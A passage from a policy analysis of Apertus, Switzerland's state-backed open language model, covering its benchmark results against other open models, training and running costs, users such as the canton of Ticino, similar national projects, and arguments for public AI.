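Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first Apertus models only with other open models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the larger Apertus chat model scored 69.6 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which came out a few months earlier and is less than half the size, scored 83.7 percent. In mathematics, Apertus scored 30.8 percent and Qwen 69.2 percent. Apertus did better with rare languages, beating Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

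Liip, a Zurich digital agency, compared Apertus with a commercial model in its chatbot for questions about the city. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from July 2024, won on 9 questions, Apertus won on 3, and 8 were ties. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its launch, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

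The table shows the results that Xu and colleagues published for version 1.5, in percent and with reasoning modes switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
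| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Version 1.5 is a large improvement, and it follows instructions almost as well as the best open models. But Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released 19 months earlier, in December 2024, still scores higher on all four tests. Llama 3.3 was not the most capable model even then, so there is little sign that Apertus has closed the two-year gap.

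Openness explains only part of the difference. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also publishes the training data for its OLMo model, which beats Apertus on three of the four tests with less than half as many parameters. Apertus's developers devoted more of its training to languages other than English. Before any chat training, Apertus 1.5 scored 59 percent on a multilingual version of MMLU, and OLMo scored 49 percent.

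Xu and colleagues did not test closed models, so Apertus's distance from the frontier is harder to measure. It is probably greatest on long tasks that require planning and using software. The Swiss AI Initiative warns on its *Apertus v1.5 8B* page that the model cannot use tools in its reasoning mode, which frontier models can do. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on the British institute's hacking tests, and Apertus is some way behind them.

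The gap nearly disappears on simple questions. When Liip repeated its comparison with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna won on 6 questions, Apertus 1.5 won on 2, and they tied on 12, according to its *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Even so, Liip told Ibrahim that it had not yet used Apertus for a client. Its main concern was that the answers still contained too many statements unsupported by the source documents.

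### What it cost

CSCS contributed computing time, so the estimated cost of training depends on the price assumed for a GPU hour. A $55,000 chip, the price at Isambard-AI, costs about $1.25 an hour if it runs constantly for five years. Electricity, staff and idle time might raise this to $2, the price assumed in the table. At $4, every figure would double, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

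| Training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, main run | 6 million | $12 million |
| Apertus and related research | More than 10 million | More than $20 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 31 million | $62 million |
| Hypothetical 90-day run on all of New Carlisle | 1.5 billion | $3 billion |

The main run therefore cost about 15 percent of the British AI Security Institute's basic annual budget. Including salaries would raise the total for Apertus, but would not change the comparison with the frontier much. Developers rarely publish what they spend on a training run, but in 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, over 80 times as much as the main Apertus run. The New Carlisle figure is 250 times as much, and that data centre could repeat the Apertus run in about nine hours.

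Upgrades are much cheaper than new models. For version 1.5, the team trained the large model on 2 trillion more tokens and the small one on 4 trillion more. At the speed of the first run, this would have taken about 1 million GPU hours, or $2 million. But an upgrade keeps the original model's size and weaknesses. Apertus 2.0 will probably cost far more if the team trains it from scratch.

A public model also costs money to run. Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, reports in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) that it set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours for the model, enough to run only about 13 GPUs for a year. A free service with millions of regular users would need far more, and the state would have to pay for it every year.

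### Who uses it

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Ibrahim. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project's community manager, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 organisations or projects running the model. He also knew of more than 100 modified versions.

The best government example is the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and runs the model in-house, so it doesn't have to send them to a commercial provider. A news site in Basel uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to CSCS (2026). EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the starting points for a set of medical models.

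Commercial developers can learn from the questions and complaints of a huge number of people, but a public project has few users. In September 2026 the Apertus team therefore agreed to work with Proton, a Swiss company known for its encrypted email. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton will pass on feedback that users give voluntarily.

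### Other state-backed models

The EU has funded EuroLLM, Germany has funded Teuken, Spain's national supercomputing centre built Salamandra, and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built ALLaM. In the 2025 tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, these models scored between 49 and 65 percent on MMLU, below the larger Apertus model. Most of them are much smaller than that model, and ALLaM, with 7 billion parameters, narrowly beat the smaller Apertus. The European projects have each trained their own model, and all of these are well behind the best free ones. The projects might do better if they combined their computing time and staff.

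Singapore has taken a cheaper approach. Its SEA-LION project adapts existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. A government that does this learns less about how models come to behave as they do, but it gets a more useful product for the same money.

### A public option or a way to depend less on companies

The American security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for a public option in AI, meaning models built by governments and accountable to the public instead of to shareholders. People could then choose an AI system whose makers had no commercial reason to manipulate them or hide how it worked.

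Apertus is far more transparent than commercial models, but whether it is accountable to the public is less clear. Its charter of Swiss values is public, and on average, 97 percent of survey respondents with an opinion agreed with each principle. But few people would object to principles such as preventing harm, and publishing a charter does not give citizens a way to change it. The team also used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, to score how well answers on controversial subjects followed the charter.

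Writers on public AI policy often make the more modest case that public models reduce dependence on a few suppliers without trying to match their best products. The Apertus team takes this position. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ticino's translation service shows that this can work, because translating official letters does not require frontier capabilities such as hacking a network. But this approach takes little business away from the large developers and gives a government little extra bargaining power when it needs a frontier model.

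### Do free open-weight models make it unnecessary?

Critics can object that governments already have free alternatives. Ticino could run Qwen or Llama on its own servers and keep its documents just as private. Those models do better on most of the Apertus team's own tests, and others have already paid to train them. Supporters of a public model can reply with arguments about training data, languages and continued availability.

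The argument about training data is strong, but it matters to relatively few users, such as security agencies and researchers, and much less to a translation office. Someone could create a backdoor in a model by planting text in its training data. A security agency could search Apertus's training data for such text, but with most open-weight models it could only test the finished model and hope to find the trigger. AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know exactly what data a model has learned from.

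The evidence on languages is mixed. Artificialy told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translation between the Swiss national languages. In October 2026 the Romansh language organisation Lia Rumantscha reported a clear improvement in the model's Romansh, to which the organisation's own translation system had contributed (persoenlich.com, *Lia Rumantscha*, 2026). But on a test of knowledge about Switzerland written by the Apertus team, the first large Apertus scored 67 percent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74 percent. The small version of Apertus 1.5 scored 65 percent on the same test, compared with 68 percent for a Qwen model of similar size. A government that mainly wants better Romansh could pay for good Romansh texts and translations and publish them for every developer to use.

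The best reason for a state to keep building models is to ensure that it continues to have up-to-date ones. A company cannot take back a model that a government has downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones or change the licence for future versions. The old model would then slowly go out of date. A country with a trained team and a suitable supercomputer could still update it or build a replacement.

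This insurance has limits. Even if CSCS stopped all other work on Alps's 10,752 GH200 chips, it would need about four months to match the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Better training methods would let the team get more from the same machine, but companies would benefit from them too. The team promises new weights at least twice a year, but its first major update took almost 11 months. The insurance will lapse if the team breaks up, and the ETH Board's current funding ends in 2028.

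The insurance costs around $20 million for computing, plus salaries, which is affordable for a rich country and cheap for a group of countries. Most governments could adapt an existing model, as Singapore does, and contribute to one shared team that can train a model from scratch. The EU could support such a team with the free computing time at its AI gigafactories that it plans to offer for open frontier models.
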